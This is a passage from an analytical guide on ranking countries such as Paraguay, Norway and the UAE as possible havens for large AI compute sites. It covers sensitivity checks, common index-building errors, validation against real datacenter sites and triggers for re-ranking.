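Paraguay comes first in five of the six versions and second in the other. The other four countries have no stable order. With equal weights, only 0.03 separates third place from fifth, and changing a single regulation mark moves a country's score by 0.04. These results support ranking Paraguay first and the other four as tied.

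The handbook also describes a method that doesn't let strengths make up for weaknesses at all. It compares two countries at a time and counts the measures on which each does better. Here the results form a cycle, in which Norway beats Saudi Arabia, Saudi Arabia beats the UAE, the UAE beats Kazakhstan, and Kazakhstan beats Norway. The handbook lists such cycles as a drawback of the method. No country beats Paraguay, although Saudi Arabia draws with it.

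Paraguay's lead depends mostly on the judgement that Crusoe will have 106 MW of IT power running there in 2029. With equal weights, Paraguay would lose first place if that figure were below 71 MW, and it would fail the chip gate below 32 MW. Iceland's rank depends heavily on a missing figure, its AI computing capacity. It would come last of six with 32 MW and third with 90 MW.

The result also applies only to this customer. A commercial developer planning another large site would need a firm surplus for at least five years, and Paraguay fails that gate if demand keeps growing as fast as it did in 2025. For an American regulator, a gate excluding any site within US reach would remove all five countries.

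Large indices test many more versions. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026) combines seven ways of scaling with three sets of weights and two formulas, which gives 42 versions, and adds four rankings based only on countries' positions. The Joint Research Centre's *COIN Tool* implements many of the handbook's recommendations, but a spreadsheet is enough for five countries.

### Five common errors

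The most damaging error is to count announced capacity as real. Counting the 6 GW that Humain has announced would raise Saudi Arabia's chip score to 1.00 and move the country narrowly ahead of Paraguay. An analyst can spot this error when a country's rank falls sharply without its planned sites, or when its plans far exceed the available money or power. In Paraguay, developers have asked for eight times as much power as the state electricity company can offer. Ordinary cloud services can also inflate the count, and Prabhakar and colleagues warn against treating a general cloud region as a large cluster of AI chips.

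A national average can hide a site with cheap power. Power costs $110 per MWh in Dubai and $70 in Abu Dhabi, so a simple average of the two would cut the UAE's price score from 0.50 to 0.28, even though Stargate is in Abu Dhabi. A contract or regional price far from the national figure is a sign of this problem. Even detailed models have it. Qu and colleagues estimated construction costs for more than 4,000 regions, but they treated the power system of every country outside the major datacenter markets as a single point. Of the five finalists, they modeled only Norway's grid in more detail. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) compares sites and regions within the United States, which is a better approach where the data exist.

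Analysts can also mistake missing data for weak rules. When this happens, the countries with the least published material all end up at the lax end of the ranking. The provisional zeros for inspection in Tajikistan and Uzbekistan may reflect this mistake. The OECD handbook quotes two statisticians who called filling in missing values "both seductive and dangerous", because a complete table looks more reliable than it is. The analyst should calculate the ranking with each doubtful mark at its lowest and highest plausible values, and publish both positions. Paraguay, for instance, would still come first with an extra mark for inspection.

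Double counting is harder to spot. In Kazakhstan, the chip mark and the operator mark both measure American power over Firebird's building. Counting that power once moves Kazakhstan from third to second and the UAE from fourth to third. In a large index, correlation between two columns is a warning sign but, according to the handbook, doesn't prove double counting. With five countries, it is more useful to ask which government would act on each mark. If the same government would act on two marks, they probably belong together.

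Old prices are the easiest error to make. Four sets of Paraguayan prices for large users appeared in 2026:

| Price per MWh | What it is |
|---|---|
| $25 to $45 | The April decree's rate at 220 kV, withdrawn in June |
| $34.26 to $45.54 | The state company's new tariff for AI datacenters, for energy alone |
| $48.91 | The contract price for Crusoe's site at 220 kV |
| $56.39 | The contract price while the site is still connected at 23 kV |

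The second row's price is lower than the contract price, but customers also pay for the capacity they reserve (Bogarín, 2026, *Tarifa para centros de IA*). The higher contract price comes from Bogarín (2026), *¿Es beneficioso para la ANDE?*, and could apply to the site's first chips. On the scale here, these prices range from 1.00 down to 0.65. When two sources disagree about a price, the analyst should check the date, the voltage and what the price includes before choosing one. The contract price rises every year, so a correct figure from 2026 will be too low by 2029.

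### Checking the ranking against real sites

The OECD handbook recommends comparing a composite score with a measurable outcome it should predict. For compute havens, the obvious choice is where companies have built AI sites.

The first check is whether AI sites have opened in countries the analyst never considered. One has opened in Armenia, which was not among the twelve. Firebird's site there would fail today's chip gate but could pass by 2029 if the company expands it as promised, so Armenia belongs in the next ranking.

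The second check applies the method to an earlier date. In the Oxford census of October 2023, none of the twelve countries had a cloud region with chips well suited to training. A chip gate based on that census would have excluded them all, yet five of them could host a large run by 2029. A count of running chips is therefore a poor forecast for the next few years, and construction work and export licences are better evidence.

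Outside models offer a third check, but only on a country's ability to host datacenters. Qu and colleagues found that Canada, the Nordic countries and the Arabian Peninsula were the best places to receive capacity that was stuck in connection queues elsewhere. In their slow-growth scenario, Canada took 47% of the capacity that moved and Norway 18%. That supports keeping Norway and the Gulf states among the finalists. The model doesn't measure AI rules, so it can't show whether any of these places is a haven.

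The ranking should not match the overall map of AI datacenters. In *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) project that North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific will host more than 90% of the leading firms' AI computing capacity. Each of the six large American companies they studied had its own priorities. For example, Microsoft and Oracle mostly followed regulation and tax incentives, while Google and Meta looked for renewable power and good network links. These findings don't show where a secretive group would go. Good conditions don't guarantee a site either, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues found no major publicly known AI cluster operating in Australia, Italy or South Korea.

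A fairer test of the regulation scores would compare countries with similar power prices and construction times but different AI rules. If countries with lax rules attracted no more AI sites than those with strict rules, the regulation score would still show where oversight is missing, but it would not predict where developers go. The study of data-transfer limits in 158 countries found no sign of displacement to nearby countries. Nobody has yet run the same test for AI rules, and few of those rules are old enough to have affected where companies build.

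### When to rank again

The analyst should recalculate the ranking whenever an event could change whether a country passes a gate, or change several of its marks at once, instead of waiting for an annual update.

| Event | Expected | What to recalculate |
|---|---|---|
| The first Stargate UAE building opens | December 2026 or later | The UAE's chip gate for today |
| G42's exemption from US chip licensing ends | April 2027 | The UAE's foreign reach |
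| The first chips start running at Ekibastuz, Narvik or Crusoe's site in Paraguay | 2027 | That country's chip gate and score |
| The EU AI Act becomes part of the EEA Agreement | Uncertain | Local rules in Iceland and Norway, for models sold in Europe |
| Brazil and Paraguay agree new financial terms for Itaipú | Uncertain | Paraguay's price and surplus |
| The United States changes a country's licensing status | Any time | That country's foreign reach |
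| A large shipment of AI servers reaches a country that failed the chip gate | Any time | All of that country's gates and scores |

An annual update is enough for small price changes. With equal weights, Paraguay's price would have to rise from $48.91 to about $75 before the country lost first place. A change in government policy calls for an update sooner, even if it looks temporary. An analyst who updated the ranking only in January would have recorded Paraguay's special electricity decrees but missed their repeal in June.
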